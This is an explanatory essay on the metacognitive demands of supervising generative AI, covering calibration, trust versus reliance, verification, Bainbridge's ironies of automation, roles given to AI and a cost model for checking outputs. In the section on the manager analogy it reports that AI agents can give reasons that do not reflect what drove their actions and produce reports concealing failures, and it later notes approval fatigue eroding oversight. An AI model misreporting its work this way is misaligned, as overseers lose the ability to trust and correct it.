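# The metacognitive demands of working with AI, and how the role given to the AI changes them

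## What metacognition, trust and reliance mean when a person works with an AI

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. People who work with generative AI need it to decide what to hand over, say what they want, judge what comes back and know how far to trust that judgement. Psychologists have studied metacognition mostly through memory and learning, while engineers have separately studied trust in autopilots and other automatic machinery. Research on people and AI borrows from both fields, whose terms are not always compatible.

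A finance manager might ask an AI system for a quarterly budget report and within a minute have eight pages, with a table of spending by department, a forecast and a clearly written summary. The report will carry her signature and the board will act on it, but she did none of the calculations. She can sign it as it is, compare the figures with the company's ledger, give the AI new instructions, or build the report by hand. The sensible choice depends on how good the report is, which she does not yet know, and on how well she can judge its quality, which she may not know either.

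The ledger, with the invoices and bank statements behind it, is her ground truth, the independent standard for deciding whether a figure is right. The ledger can contain mistakes too, but it did not come from the AI, so comparing the report with it can expose an error. Some parts of the report have no such standard. For example, nobody can look up whether the summary strikes the right tone for the board, so it is much harder to say how accurately she judged it.

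### Monitoring and control

The developmental psychologist John Flavell popularised the idea of metacognition in the late 1970s, while trying to understand how children become aware of their own thinking. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, gave it the form that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Metacognition* still presents. They divided thinking into two levels. The object level does the ordinary work, such as when the manager reads a figure, remembers last year's and subtracts. The meta-level holds a running model of that work. Monitoring passes information from the object level to the meta-level. The manager notices, for example, that she has not followed how the AI split the rent between departments. Control passes information back to the object level to start, continue or stop an action. She then rereads the paragraph, opens the ledger or decides that she has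 seen enough.

Control returns no information, so it needs monitoring to guide it, and monitoring is fallible. Nelson and Narens treated people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds, and compared introspection to a telescope whose distortions should be studied along with its images. One source of distortion is fluency, the ease with which a person processes something. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, when people reason in a hurry, the fluency of their own responses can give them an illusion of being correct. A manager who reads a well-written summary with ease could similarly mistake that ease for understanding.

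Their account of a student preparing for an exam also applies to the budget report. The student sets a target for how well she must know each item, judges how well she knows it now, and stops studying when her judgement reaches the target. The manager's target is how confident she should be before signing, and she stops looking when she feels that confident. If she overestimates how confident she should be in the report, she stops too early and has no sign that she did.

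Metacognitive demand is the amount of monitoring and control that a task or system requires of its user. Cognitive load is broader and covers all the mental effort of a task. Researchers usually ask people to rate it themselves, for example on the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire that covers effort, time pressure and frustration, among other things. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, illustrate the difference with prompt writing. Working out what one wants from the system is a metacognitive demand, which adds to cognitive load. Having to type the request instead of speaking it also adds to cognitive load, but involves hardly any metacognitive demand.

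A high load rating therefore doesn't show what caused the load. If the manager copies 300 figures from one spreadsheet to another, she will finish tired without having asked herself whether she understood them. A low rating could mean that her tool made the report easier to judge, or that she stopped judging it. The demand is what the task requires, and people can fail to meet it without feeling any strain.

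### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Suppose the board sends the manager ten questions about the budget. She answers them with the AI's report in front of her, and beside each answer she writes how likely she thinks it is to be right. Her estimates average 85%. An accountant then checks the answers against the ledger and finds that seven of the ten, or 70%, are correct. Her overconfidence is the difference between her average confidence and her accuracy, which is 15 percentage points.

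Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right about 70% of the time when she is 70% confident, and about 90% of the time when she is 90% confident. Ten answers are far too few to establish anyone's calibration, but they can show what the average leaves out. Two of the manager's colleagues, Ruth and Omar, answer the same ten questions. Both get seven right, and both have an average confidence of 85%.

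| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on each of the seven right answers | 94% | 85% |
| Confidence on each of the three wrong answers | 64% | 85% |
| Average confidence | 85% | 85% |
| Overconfidence | 15 points | 15 points |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 30 points | 0 points |

The last row is a simple measure of metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls it "discrimination", and other authors use "resolution" for closely related measures. If Ruth has time to look up three answers in the ledger and picks the three she is least sure of, she finds every error. Omar's confidence doesn't help him choose, and three answers picked at random would contain 0.9 errors on average. Telling both of them to be 15 points less confident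 would correct their average confidence, but Omar still wouldn't know which answers to check.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, relate this distinction to the Brier score, a measure of how accurate probability judgements are. For each answer, take the stated probability *f* and the outcome *c*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and square the difference. The average of (*f* − *c*)² is the score, and lower is better. Ruth scores 0.125 and Omar 0.233. The score breaks down into *O* + *C* − *R*:

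- *O* depends only on the share of right answers. With seven out of ten it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both of them.
- *C* is the calibration term, which compares each level of confidence with the share of right answers at that level. Ruth does worse here, 0.125 against Omar's 0.023, because none of the answers that she held at 64% was right.
- *R* is resolution, the extent to which accuracy differs from one level of confidence to another. It is 0.21 for Ruth and zero for Omar.

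Ruth does better than Omar only on resolution. Her calibration is worse than his when measured level by level, even though their averages are both off by 15 points.

Sensitivity also depends on how well a person does the underlying task. Even a very self-aware person who answers by coin toss cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau therefore define metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to performance. They compare *d*′, a standard measure of how well a person tells two things apart, with meta-*d*′, the value of *d*′ that would produce the same confidence ratings in someone who made ideal use of the evidence. A ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ of 1 is ideal, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence is lost when the person rates their confidence. This correction matters for AI because AI help can change how many answers people get right, and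 therefore their measured sensitivity, even if their skill at judging themselves stays the same.

A single question such as "How good are you at spotting mistakes, from one to ten?" cannot measure any of this. Someone who rates herself too highly may dislike giving low marks, or she may not notice her errors. To distinguish the two, researchers need her confidence rating for each answer and a record of whether that answer was correct.

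### Trust, reliance and checking

Confidence in this sense is about the manager's own judgement, while trust is about the AI. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. The manager can have one without the other. She may think the system is excellent but doubt that she would notice its mistakes, or think it is poor but feel sure that she would catch every mistake.

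The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See describe this 1995 definition as the most widely used. *Trust Us* links the two definitions through perceived risk, which people weigh against their attitude to form an intention. The manager might let the AI draft an internal note but not work on the board's figures, while holding the same opinion of the system in both cases.

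Reliance is a behaviour: acting on the AI's output. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour, and other factors can intervene along the way. A person may trust a system but not use it because they have no time to set it up or because it takes more effort than it saves. A person may also rely on a system without trusting it. For example, a manager who doubts the AI's arithmetic may sign its report because the deadline is in ten minutes and there is no other report to sign. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a measure of behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) makes the point that neither a high nor a low trust score establishes good judgement. Good judgement depends on whether trust changes with evidence of how the system performs, and whether the person's action suits the risk of the task.

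Checking, or verification, means testing an output against something other than itself before acting on it. For example, a person can check the AI's travel costs by comparing them with the ledger. Rereading the travel paragraph may be a sensible act of metacognitive control, but it isn't checking. Some cases are harder to classify. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) mentions asking a chatbot for a new answer or for its reasoning, as well as looking facts up in outside sources. A new answer is a different output, but it comes from the same system and may repeat the same error, so it is a much weaker test than the ledger.

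Pyae argues that much earlier work treated trust and verification as opposites, so that more of one meant less of the other. Whether people behave that way should be settled by evidence rather than by definition. An accountant may check a system she trusts because her profession expects it. Checking is also hard to observe. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of conversations show what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions. A chat log would not show, for example, that the manager opened the ledger in another window.

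Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used similar terms for automation, with "misuse" meaning over-reliance on it and "disuse" meaning rejecting automation that would have helped. Identifying either error requires knowing whether the output was right, because a person can sign off on wrong figures in the same way as right ones.

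Researchers can be more exact about reliance when a person commits to an answer, then sees the AI's advice, then makes a final decision. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) set out the possible combinations of right and wrong answers. The informative combinations are those where either the person or the AI, but not both, is right at the start.

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
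|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person relied on the AI correctly |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person relied on themselves correctly |

When the person and the AI agree from the start, the final answer cannot show whether the person used the advice. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well on a simple count of right decisions, but Raees and Papangelis do not count that as appropriate reliance, which requires telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. The finance manager fits the table badly because she never drew up a budget of her own, and people doing generative work often don't produce their own version first. An observer could establish whether she accepted a wrong figure, but not whether the AI's output had led her to abandon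 a right one.

Calibration here always means the match between confidence and accuracy. Lee and See use the word differently, for the match between a person's trust and the system's capability, and they call the two kinds of mismatch "overtrust" and "distrust". Their related idea of functional specificity is also useful. A manager whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the AI to add up a column but doubts its forecasts, while a less discerning colleague has one opinion of the whole system.

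### Role framing and role perception

Role framing means describing an AI as a tool, an employee, a consultant or something else while the system or its output stays the same. For example, two offices might receive the same budget report, but one cover note describes it as the output of a budgeting tool, and the other attributes it to Alex, an AI employee on the finance team.

Role perception is the role a user believes the AI has, regardless of how others label it. The manager who reads about Alex may still think of it as a tool like a spreadsheet. Another user may assign a role without prompting, like the respondent who described a chatbot to Pyae as "my secretary who knows everything". Perceived roles such as manager, consultant or ground truth carry different assumptions about who makes decisions and who is responsible for the result.

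Such descriptions could plausibly affect trust. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they know nothing about because the role requires education and is regulated. Giving an AI a job title may lead users to trust it in the same way, even though it has no professional training or licence. Or users may disregard the title and treat Alex like any other software.

Framing and perception also need different kinds of study. When researchers randomly assign descriptions of an AI, any resulting difference in checking is an effect of the description. Perception is harder to study because researchers cannot assign it directly. If people who call their AI an assistant check its work more than people who call it an expert, seeing it as an assistant may have led them to check more, or years of catching its mistakes may have led them to call it an assistant.

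## Theory: why supervising generative AI demands metacognition

In early studies of people using generative AI, some users did not know how to begin a prompt. Others accepted code after a glance, or spent a long time repairing a suggestion and then threw it away. Tankelevitch and colleagues gave the first full statement of the idea of metacognitive demand in a 2024 paper. They argue that these problems all arise because working with generative AI requires people to monitor and control their own thinking more than doing the work by hand does.

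They combined older findings from psychology with early user studies, many of them about programming, and listed questions for others to test, but ran no experiment themselves. Their account rests on four abilities, two for monitoring and two for control. The monitoring abilities are self-awareness, which here means knowing what one is trying to achieve, and well-adjusted confidence, which covers both calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. The control abilities are splitting a task into parts and metacognitive flexibility, which means changing approach when the current one isn't working.

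### One email, from the first prompt to a settled habit

Suppose the finance manager has to email a senior colleague to say that the budget report will be late and to ask for comments on a draft. She has written hundreds of emails like this, and by hand she would find the right tone without describing it to herself. An AI system has no information about the colleague unless she supplies it, so she has to specify that the reader is senior, that another department caused the delay but the email shouldn't say so, and that she needs an answer by Thursday. To write these instructions, she first has to notice what she usually does out of habit. She may also have to divide the job, for example by asking the system to combine her notes, then cut them to two paragraphs, then adjust the tone.

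Tankelevitch and colleagues cite studies in which people found this step hard. Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Choice Over Control*, compared writers who gave an AI explicit instructions with writers who let it work from the text they had already typed. Writing explicit instructions was much harder because writers had to stop thinking about their argument and think about the system. In a study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, people with no expertise in prompting tried to improve a chatbot, and some struggled even to get started.

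The first draft comes back too stiff. Her prompt may have been vague, the system may be poor at this kind of email, or she may have been unlucky, since the same prompt can produce a different draft each time. Whether she should rewrite the prompt, write the email herself or try again depends on the cause, but nothing on the screen shows it. Zamfirescu-Pereira's participants drew firm conclusions from a few attempts, and some avoided effective prompts even after the interviewer had shown them that the prompts worked. Tankelevitch and colleagues interpret this as poorly adjusted confidence and low flexibility, though they accept that the system's lack of feedback was part of the cause.

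People need not settle their goals before they start. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that users often arrive without fully formed intentions and discover them along the way. Tankelevitch and colleagues also allow for goals that change during the work. The manager, for example, may realise that she wants to apologise only when she reads the stiff draft. She therefore needs self-awareness again at every draft, which demands more of her than a single planning step would.

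Once the email reads well, she has to decide whether to send it, which requires well-adjusted confidence in her ability to judge it. In a study of AI-assisted chess by Chong and colleagues (2022), players' confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on the AI, while their confidence in the AI did not. That AI gave chess advice and generated no text, and Tankelevitch and colleagues wrote that comparable research on generative AI was still missing.

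Several things could distort her judgement at this point. Ackerman found in 2014 that people settle for less confidence the longer a problem takes them, even when they can answer "I don't know". A manager checking a long document might likewise lower her standard as she reads. Speed can also mislead her, because people judge an answer more likely to be correct when it appears sooner after the question. With an email, she may never find out how well she judged, since a curt reply from her colleague could mean that the email was too blunt or that the colleague was busy.

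After a month of such emails, she has to decide more broadly whether to use AI for this work at all, and for which parts. Tankelevitch and colleagues call this her automation strategy. She has to honestly compare the time and quality of her own writing with the time she spends specifying and checking, and then act on the answer. Some programmers who had used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, switched it off because it interrupted them. One kept it but turned off the automatic suggestions, and asked for help only with repetitive code or when unsure what to do. These programmers had noticed how the tool affected their work, though it isn't known whether their choices made them more productive.

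### Which features of generative AI create the demands

Managing a task takes some metacognition even without AI. Tankelevitch and colleagues attribute the extra demand of working with generative AI to features that it combines to an unusual degree.

Generative AI accepts open-ended input. A spreadsheet returns an error when a formula lacks a number it needs, but a generative system will usually return a plausible email however little detail the request contains, so the user gets no warning that she left something out. Sarkar and colleagues use the term "fuzzy abstraction matching" for the resulting difficulty of judging how much detail a system needs to do what the user means.

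The output is new, often long, and fluent. With a search engine, the manager could at least see who had written a page. A generated email has no earlier history for her to check, and its fluency is a poor guide to its accuracy. Seeing the system produce the email so easily may raise her confidence in the text. Tankelevitch and colleagues hypothesize that it may also raise her confidence in her own ability to evaluate it.

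These systems can also do many kinds of task, but not equally well. Because one system can draft emails, analyse spending and write code, the user has to decide for each task whether to use it. Success at one task is only weak evidence of success at the next, and the systems make some errors that no person would make. Interface design can change the balance of demands on the user. For example, automatic suggestions remove the need to write a prompt, but the user then has to work out what a suggestion is for.

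Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, argue instead that generative AI moves complexity from the user to the organisation. They draw on Tesler's Law, a principle of interface design which holds that a system has a certain amount of complexity that designers can move but not remove. Their example is Debrief, a tool at the bank Morgan Stanley that gives an adviser a summary, a draft email and updated client records about forty seconds after a client meeting. The adviser sees a simple screen, but the organisation has to maintain the data pipelines, risk controls and oversight group behind it.

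Both accounts can be right because they concern different kinds of complexity. The bank can handle data protection and model testing for every adviser at once. It cannot so easily check whether the summary matches what the client meant, because the oversight group was not in the meeting. However much the bank spends on the system, that judgement stays with the adviser because she was there.

### The user as a manager, and where the comparison fails

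Tankelevitch and colleagues compare the user to a manager delegating to a team. A manager first has to decide whether to delegate. She then has to understand her own goals, turn them into tasks that others can follow, judge the results and change the plan when necessary. Like the manager, the user keeps the parts of the job that depend most on understanding her own thinking, so she could find AI demanding even though it does most of the visible work.

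But the comparison can mislead if taken literally, because managers rely on what they know about people. If a junior accountant gets a difficult tax calculation right, his manager can reasonably assume that he can add up a column. The same inference is unsafe for a system whose errors do not follow human patterns. Zamfirescu-Pereira's participants made a similar mistake when they kept their prompts socially appropriate at the expense of what worked. Other habits carry over well, such as one developer's strategy of writing instructions as precisely as he would for "a stupid collaborator".

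An employee can also explain what went wrong. He may lie or misremember, but his manager has long practice in judging such explanations. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can give reasons that do not reflect what drove their actions and produce reports that conceal failures. Users have less experience with such misleading accounts.

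Many managers have done the work they supervise or have had some training in supervision, but anyone can use generative AI. A student who asks for a program in a language she has never learned is in a manager's position without that experience or training. The comparison with managers fits chat systems and agents better than automatic suggestions, which appear without the user delegating anything. It is also only an analogy, and Tankelevitch and colleagues do not test whether experienced managers use AI better than other people, or whether users behave differently when they think of themselves as managers.

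### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

Long before generative AI, Bainbridge (1983) raised the concern that machines leave people with a supervising job they are badly placed to do. *Ironies of Automation* discusses operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often regarded operators as unreliable and tried to replace them. But designers could automate only the tasks they knew how to specify, so operators kept the rest. They had to watch the system and take over or call for help when it failed.

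Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After months of watching a machine run the process, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. He also knows less about the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to step in suddenly has no time to prepare like this, even though something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual.

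Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge concluded from earlier studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

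Bainbridge's most serious objection to monitoring was a logical one, that it gives the operator an impossible task. A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check that those decisions are good. He cannot repeat the calculations at the computer's speed, so he can only judge "at some meta-level" whether its decisions seem acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it is unclear why his opinion should prevail.

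At her "meta-level", operators monitor the computer's decisions, whereas in Nelson and Narens's model of metacognition, people monitor their own thinking. Operators do both when they ask how far to trust their own impression that a decision is acceptable. Tankelevitch and colleagues use her work more narrowly, to show that automation can restructure a job in unproductive ways and make people switch back and forth between tasks. They add that engineers could plan for these effects in older automation because they designed it for particular settings, such as driving. Users of a general-purpose system have to manage the effects themselves.

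Her argument applies only partly to the manager's email. The half-hour limit has little bearing on it, because the manager reads a draft every few minutes instead of watching a dial that rarely changes. The manager also isn't necessarily a worse judge of the email than the AI. The loss of skill is a closer parallel, because people who stop writing or programming may lose the knowledge they need to evaluate the result. This loss is central to Mitchell and colleagues' case against current AI agents. They argue that extended use weakens the critical thinking and vigilance that oversight requires. Their position paper gathers evidence from several fields, and they describe the evidence on AI agents as still emerging.

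*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields three decades after Bainbridge and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. Bainbridge had expected something similar, because the most successful systems rarely need a person to intervene, so their operators get the least practice and may need the most training.

### From producing to specifying and checking

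When AI does the writing, the person's work moves to the beginning and the end. Sarkar (2023) described this as a shift from material production to "critical integration", in which people set objectives, choose among outputs and fit them into a larger piece of work. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, adopt this description only for cases where the AI produces a whole document or program, as it does for the finance manager. A two-year study of code completion found that developers spent more of their time on coding and less on managing projects, which does not suggest a move towards supervision. A large field experiment with office workers found that AI saved time without detectably changing the mix of their tasks.

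Agents extend the shift. Suppose she asks one to find out why travel spending is over budget and write to the department heads about it. The agent has to decide what counts as travel, which months to compare, whom to write to and how firmly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that older automated systems had a fixed set of actions, whereas agents interpret vague instructions and so have more discretion. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that giving an agent a goal also lets it choose the means, that the execution can drift from the goal, and that a small mistake can spread through later steps.

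The first instruction matters more in these conditions because it has to guide all of those choices. But according to *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Fernandes et al., 2026), users compress what they want into a brief prompt, and the gap between their intention and the agent's interpretation widens as tasks become more complex. The paper also cites studies of AI-generated charts in which the models made consequential design choices that users did not notice.

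The last check matters more when there are fewer earlier ones. Suppose the AI has misread the manager's request, and she has an even chance of noticing each time she checks the work. In a chat where she reads five successive drafts, she would miss the misreading every time in about 3% of cases (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If an agent does the whole job and she checks only at the end, she would miss it half the time, and the agent may have sent the emails before she looks. This calculation overstates the chat's advantage because the five checks are not independent. Whatever kept her from noticing the problem in the first draft may also keep her from noticing it in the fifth. If she has never worked out what she wanted, extra checks will help her very little.

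Users can oversee an agent during a long run as well as before and after it. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes interviews with 17 experienced developers who oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits in advance, planned together with the agent, monitored it as it worked and reviewed the result. Passi and Singh likewise list steering and real-time monitoring alongside auditing afterwards. An agent that asks the right question early could also reduce how much the user has to specify.

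But more opportunities to intervene do not guarantee more attention. Agents generate plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than people can read them properly, and users may stop looking at what they approve when an agent repeatedly asks for permission, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Bainbridge had argued that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them at a speed and by methods that people can follow. Few people would accept an agent slowed to their reading speed, because much of its value comes from working faster than they do.

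The argument about long runs is plausible but still mostly theoretical. A direct test would vary the length of the run and the number of interventions, then count the errors people missed. Existing questionnaires offer little help. *Beyond AI Literacy* finds that measures of AI competence omit several decisions that agents create, such as how to reconcile the work of parallel agents, or whether to close a job when some checks have failed or never ran.

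### Does the theory predict anything of its own?

A sceptic could attribute most of these difficulties to workload and lack of expertise rather than metacognition. Long outputs are tiring, and tired people check less. Beginners miss errors because they don't know the subject. The concept of metacognitive demand adds something only if it leads to predictions that workload and expertise alone would not.

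| Situation | If only workload mattered | If only expertise mattered | If metacognition matters too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people have the same skill and workload, but one is more confident | They use the AI alike | They use the AI alike | They use it differently |
| The AI makes the same errors in smoother prose | Checking stays the same or improves, because reading takes less effort | Checking stays the same | Readers become more confident and check less |
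| The interface makes people state their goals, which takes effort | The work gets worse | The work stays the same | The work can improve despite the effort |

The best evidence for the first row comes from studies of cognitive offloading, the use of outside aids to reduce mental work. People who are less confident in their memory set more reminders. Tankelevitch and colleagues, citing Boldt and Gilbert (2019) among others, stress that confidence influences this decision even when researchers control for how well people actually perform. Neither workload nor expertise readily explains this effect. But setting a reminder is a much simpler decision than handing over a report, and someone who sets a reminder doesn't have to check whether it is true.

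The findings on fluency and speed relate to the second row and come mainly from short laboratory tasks. For the third row, Kewenig and colleagues report that an interface that made people specify goals and steps led to better writing and higher workload ratings. The writing may have improved simply because the AI received better instructions.

It is harder to separate metacognition from expertise than from workload. Metacognitive sensitivity depends partly on skill at the task, so measuring it would make experts seem better judges of themselves than they are. A convincing test would have to measure metacognitive efficiency instead. The evidence about beginners is also mixed. Some less experienced programmers relied on Copilot before attempting a task themselves, but Kazemitabaar and colleagues found no over-reliance among novices who were learning to program with AI.

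Tankelevitch and colleagues would probably reply that their account overlaps with the other two explanations rather than competing with them. They treat metacognitive demand as one contributor to cognitive load, and they describe expert programmers as good at identifying goals and dividing up tasks, so expertise partly consists of metacognition. They could add that the diagnosis changes the remedy. If the problem were only workload, the remedy would be shorter output, or an accounting course if it were only expertise. But if the manager cannot tell which of her judgements to doubt, she needs practice with feedback on her confidence, and there is evidence from other fields that such training works.

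This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves the theory with a measurement problem. A confident manager may refuse to rely on the AI and write an email herself because she trusts her own writing. She may also rely on it carelessly, sending its email unread because she trusts her ability to spot a bad one at a glance. High confidence would explain both decisions. Researchers can test the theory on her only if they measure her confidence in doing the task separately from her confidence in judging the result, and say beforehand which should determine what she does.

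## Theory: AI as manager, consultant or ground truth, and when checking pays

Comparing an AI user to a manager describes only one way to divide work between a person and an AI. The AI can also set the work, give advice, or supply an answer that the person treats as correct. Researchers have no established scale for these roles, and no known study compares them directly. Each role gives the person different things to monitor and different reasons to check.

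### One contract clause in four roles

Suppose the finance manager's company pays £400 a month for office cleaning and wants to stop at the end of June. One clause of the contract requires sixty days' written notice, so the AI gives 1 May as the last date for posting the letter. That is too late because, under another clause eleven pages later, a posted letter counts as received only two working days after posting. If the notice arrives late, the company has to pay for July as well.

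As a manager, the AI sets or assigns the work and the person carries it out. For example, the company gives an AI system access to its contracts, and the system adds a task to the finance manager's list: end the cleaning contract and post the notice by 1 May. The system has chosen both the goal and the date. She has to notice whether she understands the task and whether anything about it should make her stop and ask. It is less clear who is responsible if the date is wrong. She may blame whoever set up the system, but the system can't pay any money owed to the cleaning firm.

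As a consultant, the AI advises and the person decides. She gives it the contract, asks how the company could leave and which dates matter, then reads the notice clause and picks a date herself. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls this *belief delegation*, where a person hands over the inquiry but keeps the final say over what to believe, as in "research this; I'll decide". She has to monitor whether she understands the advice and could tell if it were bad. If she never forms her own view, the AI has in effect made the decision.

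The roles can also be reversed, so that the user is the manager, delegating work to the AI and answering for the result. For example, she tells the AI to work out the date, write the letter and book the courier. She has set the goal and can reject the work, but the AI makes many small decisions, including which clauses to read. She has to monitor her own instructions as well as the finished letter.

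When the AI is ground truth, the person accepts its answer as correct without checking it independently. For example, she asks for the last date, reads "1 May" and puts it in her calendar. She would need to ask herself whether it is safe to leave this answer unchecked, but nothing in the exchange prompts her to.

| Role | Who sets the goal | Who decides | Who answers for errors | What the person must monitor |
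|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as manager | The AI, within limits the company set | The AI | Unclear: the person, the system's owner or the company | Whether she understands the task, and when to question it |
| AI as consultant | The person | The person | The person | Whether she can judge the advice, and has a view of her own |
| User as manager | The person | The AI on details, the person on the result | The person | Whether her instructions were complete and the result meets them |
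| AI as ground truth | The person | The person in name, the AI in effect | The person, often without expecting to | Whether it is safe not to check |

The wording of a request may not reveal the AI's role. "When must we give notice?" could be a question to a consultant or to an oracle, depending on what the user does with the answer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) defines delegation as a transfer of decision authority, which includes letting the AI's output stand without revision. By that definition, a manager who signs a letter unread has delegated just as much as a user who copies the AI's date into her calendar. But the manager still regards the contract as the standard for the letter, even if she hasn't checked the letter against it.

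Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, sorts uses of language models by how much judgement people delegate and how much control they keep over the knowledge the system draws on. The finance manager keeps more control if she supplies the contract than if she asks what notice cleaning firms usually require. In one of his case studies, on contract termination in public administration, the interface and the institution's framing can hide how much judgement people have delegated. Mühlhoff argues that using language models is ethically defensible only if people can still judge independently and justify the decision. This seems to rule out the AI as manager or ground truth for any decision that somebody must justify, even if the AI were usually right.

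### Why the ground-truth role differs in kind

A consultant's hurried client and a careless manager can both miss the clause about posting. But if either reads it later, she will recognise the AI's date as a mistake, because she still treats the contract as the standard. A person who treats the AI's answer as the standard can't notice the error this way. If the clause seems to conflict with the answer, she may conclude that she has misread the clause.

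The Brier score also requires an outcome determined independently of the answer. If the AI's answer determined the outcome, every answer would count as right, and complete confidence in the AI would look like perfect calibration.

According to *Position* (2026), this mistake was harder to make with search engines, because they showed people several sources and left them to compare. A conversational system combines its sources into one answer, so the user can let the system decide which ones to believe. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, and a person has an answer without having judged it.

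An error may still be discovered later. The cleaning firm's July invoice would show the finance manager that the date was wrong, though too late to save the £400. Ethan Mollick makes a similar point about satellite navigation in One Useful Thing's *On Working with Wizards*. A driver soon discovers a bad route when she reaches a dead end, but a mistake in a spreadsheet that an AI has rewritten may never be noticed.

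### Tested and untested instruments

Accepting an output without checking it can be reasonable. A pharmacist doesn't weigh every dose on a second set of scales, because someone regularly tests the first set against known weights. As *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) explains, trust in a machine depends on its design, its calibration and its users' confidence in how it works, not on any authority the machine holds.

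A company could test an AI system in the same way. Suppose its lawyers work out the notice dates for 200 old contracts, compare them with the AI's dates and find that the AI got two wrong. The finance manager could then reasonably accept the AI's dates for similar contracts without opening each one, because the lawyers have already checked the AI on a sample. The test is weak evidence of how well the AI would handle a lease in another language, or how well its next version would perform. If she instead accepts a date because the answer reads well, or because last month's answer caused no trouble, she is deferring without a test, although an onlooker would see her copy the date into her calendar in both cases.

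Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can be an authority. Under Jäger's definition, presented in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), an authority must be much better placed than a person to reach her goals for knowledge in some field, and she must correctly believe that it can and will help her reach them. On some other views, an authority must also have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. *Epistemological Fault Lines* denies that current systems can form, hold or revise beliefs. Hauswald, by contrast, argues that an AI can be an authority in a functional sense because people defer to its superior knowledge much as they do to a human expert's, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026).

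The finance manager can accept the lawyers' test without settling that dispute. It matters more to her to know when deference is legitimate. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) contrasts two accounts of this. Joseph Raz requires that deferring help a person act better on reasons that already apply to her. Linda Zagzebski requires that the authority's judgement survive the person's own reflection. If the AI's dates are better than the finance manager's, Raz's condition is met even if she has never heard of the test. Zagzebski's condition takes more metacognition, because the manager needs some grounds for thinking the AI is the better judge.

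### A simple model of when checking pays

Checking has a cost, so a sensible person will not check everything. The following model is an illustration of that choice and not a finding about how people behave. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *r* × *L* > *c*

- *p* is the chance, as the person believes it to be, that the answer is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that a check would find the error.
- *r* is the share of the loss that she expects to bear.
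- *L* is the loss if the error goes through.
- *c* is the cost of the check.

The finance manager believes the AI gets 5% of notice dates wrong. She thinks a check would find 60% of the errors, since she might reread the notice clause but miss the one about posting. The loss is £400, of which she expects her department to bear 80%. Checking takes twelve minutes of her time, which costs £8.

| Case | *p* | *d* | *r* | *L* | Expected benefit | Cost | Check? |
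|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.8 | £400 | £9.60 | £8 | Yes |
| She expects to bear less of the loss | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 | £400 | £7.20 | £8 | No |
| She believes errors are rarer | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.8 | £400 | £1.92 | £8 | No |

With the other starting values unchanged, she should check whenever she believes the error rate is above about 4.2%. The lawyers found two errors in 200 contracts, which would justify a belief of 1%. Even at 3.6%, roughly the top of the 95% confidence interval, the benefit of checking would be only £6.91, less than the £8 it costs. But if she believes the rate is 1% only because the answers sound confident, and the true rate is 5%, each skipped check saves her £8 and loses her £9.60 on average. Without checking, she will not discover her mistake however much she uses the system, unless an invoice or a complaint exposes it.

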